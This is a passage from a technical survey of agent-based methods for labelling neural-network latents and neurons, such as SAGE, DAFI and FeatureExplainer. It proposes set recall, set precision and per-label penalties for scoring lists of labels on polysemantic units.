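A method that only reads stored excerpts can't check a label against inputs that nobody collected, but an agent can write those inputs. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent for latents in which GPT-5 plays every role. It starts from a latent's ten top examples on Neuronpedia and writes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the latent. (The paper puts the number at four in one place and ten in another.)

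For each hypothesis, the agent writes a test text and measures the latent's activation on it. The agent can then accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine its wording, or keep it and try a different text. When testing ends, the agent combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation, which can list several senses.

The tests are good at exposing labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one latent in Qwen3 4B described negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't".

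Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method on ten random latents from each of four layers in each of three models. They had a language model write sentences from each label and counted how many reached half of the latent's highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, this share was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 with the agent. The correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out examples rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Omitting a sense from a label lowers only the correlation, so the agent seems to make labels more precise but not much more complete.

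Some explanations list two senses. One latent responds to "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "hamster" or "Amsterdam". All four activating words contain m, s and t in that order, so a spelling pattern may connect them. In other explanations, the second item is not a sense. One describes a control that failed to activate the latent, and another notes that the activation extends to a comma after "Suddenly". Counting the items would therefore overstate the number of senses. Han and colleagues don't say how many latents they consider polysemantic.

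### A second test of SAGE

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran SAGE on 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B and compared it with a new agent, DAFI. A language model wrote texts that should activate the latent according to its label, and near misses that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. SAGE scored 78.3% and DAFI 91.4%, and each used about 0.8 million language-model tokens per latent.

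Like other tests on texts written to fit a label, this one can give a perfect score to a label that omits most of a unit's senses. The near misses don't help much, because they are unlikely to include a sense unrelated to the label.

DAFI's repair rules also favor narrower labels. If texts that fit the label fail to activate the latent, the rule is to narrow the label, which makes sense. If near misses activate it, the rule is to add exclusions and write harder near misses. But those activations may instead mean that the label is too narrow and needs another sense.

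One of DAFI's tools is more promising for finding omitted senses. It inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the latent. It requires no label or stored examples, and Liu and colleagues report that it recovered activating tokens absent from the available examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. The tool could find "Socrates" for this latent even if every top example mentioned Los Angeles. It would work less well for a sense that depends on a longer phrase or on the topic of a paragraph.

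When DAFI started from these short tests, its labels reached 88.5% after refinement, slightly below the 91.4% they reached when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. The two starting points probably miss different senses, so they could complement each other.

### Ties between hypotheses

FeatureExplainer, the agent that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published in May 2026, has an explicit rule for detecting polysemantic latents. For each hypothesis about a latent's meaning, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including a detection test, a language model's rating of the label, and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. If at least two hypotheses with distinct meanings score well enough and none beats another across the measures, it flags the latent as polysemantic and includes all the competing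 hypotheses in its report.

The test affects whether labels for real senses get tied scores. If the activating examples show A, B and C in their true proportions, the scores are far apart, with an F1 of 0.82 for "A", 0.33 for "B" and 0.18 for "C". Texts written separately for each hypothesis would give all three labels an equal chance to score well. But labels can also tie when a latent has only one sense, for instance if both labels are vague.

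The paper shows one flagged latent in detail. The two leading hypotheses, "coding snippets and equations" and terms related to medical research, had similar average ranks (2.29 and 2.57). But code and equations activated the latent 13 standard deviations more than the controls did, while medical research activated it only one standard deviation more, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.064). The evidence for the second sense therefore comes mainly from the other measures, most of which depend on a language model's judgement.

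Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the agent on 1,600 latents with GPT-4o mini alone, but they don't report how many latents they flagged. That count would have been useful even with an imperfect flagging rule.

Their main evidence that the agent improves on one-shot labels is how often a rewritten label ranked first: for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker than it sounds. The agent went through up to four rounds of rewriting, so the original usually competed against four rewrites. If all five labels were equally good, a rewrite would come first 80% of the time. Only Claude's figure is higher, by the equivalent of two latents out of 60, and GPT-4o mini's original labels won nearly twice as often as chance would predict. (The agent can stop early, which would lower the 80% somewhat.)

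FeatureExplainer is at least cheap, at $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o mini. It made 13 language-model calls and processed about 17,000 tokens for each latent. It cost 34 times as much as a one-shot label but used only about 2% of the tokens that SAGE needed in the test by Liu and colleagues.

### Keeping more than the best candidate

Some methods already write several labels and discard all but one, so a simpler approach is to keep more of them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method for image models, called Describe-and-Dissect. It captions the images that most activate a neuron, then has GPT-3.5 Turbo write five candidate labels summarising what most of the captions have in common. An image generator draws ten pictures of each candidate. The method normally keeps only the candidate whose pictures score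 best on how strongly they activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original images.

In a variant for polysemantic neurons, the method keeps several of the top candidate labels, or only the best one if their CLIP similarity is above 0.81. This adds almost nothing to the running time of about 39 seconds per neuron on a V100, an older data-centre graphics card.

The cut-off may not remove duplicates reliably. In the paper's own data, descriptions that different people wrote for the same neuron had an average CLIP similarity of 0.79, which is very close to the cut-off, so the rule would often treat two people's wordings as two senses. Some of those neurons may really have several senses, though, and Bai and colleagues consider the human descriptions noisy.

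A more basic limitation is that all five candidates come from a request for what most of the captions share, so a sense that appears in only two of the top images may never become a candidate. The surviving labels tend instead to describe different aspects of the same images. One neuron's labels mention polka dots, metal textures, and the textures' mostly black-and-white coloring. Bai and colleagues illustrate the variant with examples like this one but don't score the lists.

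### Scoring a list of labels

Suppose that someone gives the unit with 1,000 activating contexts the three labels "A", "B" and "C". A careless explainer then adds a false label, "D", which fits another 1,000 contexts, none of which activates the unit. Write Eᵢ for the contexts that fit label i, U for the contexts that fit at least one of the labels, and S for the activating contexts. Recall and precision then apply to the whole set of labels:

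set recall = |U ∩ S| / |S|  and  set precision = |U ∩ S| / |U|

A label's added recall is the share of S that fits this label but none of the labels before it. The table adds the four labels one at a time:

| Label added | Its own precision | Added recall | Set recall | Set precision | Set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.82 |
| "B" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| "C" | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
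| "D" (false) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Adding "D" leaves the maximum precision over the labels at 1 but lowers the average from 1 to 0.75. Neither score rises with completeness, because the label "A" alone already has a maximum and an average of 1.

Averaging a measure that includes recall is worse. The labels "A", "B" and "C" have an average F1 of 0.45 when each is tested separately against the whole unit, so publishing "A" alone would raise the score to 0.82. A pipeline that maximised this average would delete correct labels for secondary senses. Set F1 avoids this because it tests the labels together.

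Under the "or" model in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a scorer can join a list of labels with "or" and apply existing measures such as F1, intersection over union or correlation. The list as a whole therefore gets the same score as a single "or" label with the same items. The advantage of a list is that a scorer can also test each item separately and remove the ones that fail.

Set precision catches "D" only if the scorer tests contexts that fit it. A random sample of 100 inactive contexts has a 90% chance of containing none that fit, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. Testing ten texts written to fit "D" would catch it. Set recall needs real activating contexts, so a complete test would combine these with the written texts, much as Huang and colleagues did for single labels. Close negatives like those of Ma and colleagues would make the precision test stricter.

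Set precision also depends on how common each label's inputs are. If "D" fitted only ten contexts, set precision would be 0.99 even though a quarter of the labels were false. Each label's own precision is therefore worth publishing too.

### Deciding which inputs belong to a sense

Unlike scoring a set of labels together, scoring each label on its own sense requires someone to decide which sense an input shows. For example, testing the label "B" requires held-out examples of B.

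Measuring each label's recall is circular if each activating context is assigned to whichever label fits it. If the label "B" fitted only 100 of sense B's 200 contexts, the other 100 would be assigned to no label. "B" would still have a recall of 1, because recall would be calculated only on the contexts assigned to it.

A program could instead group the contexts before anyone writes labels. This removes the circularity but brings back the clustering errors described in the previous section. If the program put 100 of A's contexts in the same group as B's 200, a perfect label for B would have a recall of 0.67 on that group. People could sort the contexts without seeing the labels, but that is slow, and they would first have to agree on whether cat faces and cat legs are one sense or two. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* similarly argues that nobody can check directly that a latent has one concept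 without first fixing a list of concepts and how fine-grained they should be.

An explainer could read the contexts that fit no label and write another label for them. Their share is one minus the set recall. Repeating this step would let a method recover senses missing from its first draft, provided that the new contexts come from the whole activation range. SAGE partly does this. Before it finishes, its agent checks whether any strongly activating tokens remain untested, but it chooses from the same ten top examples that produced the hypotheses.

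Overlapping labels are also hard to score because the recall each one adds depends on their order. For example, if "any populated place" comes first among *NeuronScope*'s three labels for the town neuron, the other two add nothing, but if "Rolla" comes first, all three may add something. A scorer could instead measure how much the set's recall falls when it removes each label, but two identical labels would then both appear worthless. To avoid this, it would have to remove redundant labels one at a time and recalculate after each removal.

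### A price for each extra label

Adding labels to a list can't lower set recall, and adding accurate but trivial labels doesn't lower set precision. An explainer could write 1,000 labels that each described one activating context, and the list would score perfectly on those contexts but be useless to a reader. Testing on held-out contexts would expose that list, but not one that split a single sense into ten accurate fragments.

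One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from set F1 for every label after the first:

| Labels | No penalty | Penalty of 0.02 | Penalty of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| "A", "B" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| "A", "B", "C" | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The complete list scores highest with the smaller penalty, but with the larger one the best list leaves out C. The penalty determines how rare a sense can be and still get a label, so the right value depends on the use. Someone searching for every unit that responds to a topic would want a small penalty, while someone who needs a quick description might accept a large one. Another option is to compare a list's set recall with that of an equally long list of labels for other units, which would show how much of the recall comes from length alone.

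### What each method reports

None of these methods publishes added recall, and none publishes set recall and set precision for its lists of labels:

| Method | Scores for separate labels | Scores for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Best and average score of the five labels | Similarity of the labels to one another |
| *NeuronScope* | Correlation, but no separate results for each sense | Number of labels, and one score per neuron |
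| SAGE | Accepts or rejects each hypothesis, but publishes no scores for them | Share of written sentences that activate the latent, and correlation on held-out examples |
| FeatureExplainer | Seven measures and an average rank | A polysemanticity flag, but no total |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A ranking of the candidates | None for the variant with several labels |

*NeuronScope* doesn't explain how it combines the scores of a neuron's labels into one score. An average would mean something very different from a maximum, as the example with "D" shows.

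SAGE comes closest to set-level scoring because it tests the combined explanation. Its correlation should fall if the explanation omits a sense that the held-out examples contain. The other score is less dependable for a list of labels, because the language model might write all its sentences about the first sense, leaving a false second label untested. Requiring the same number of sentences for each label would fix this and also give each label its own precision.
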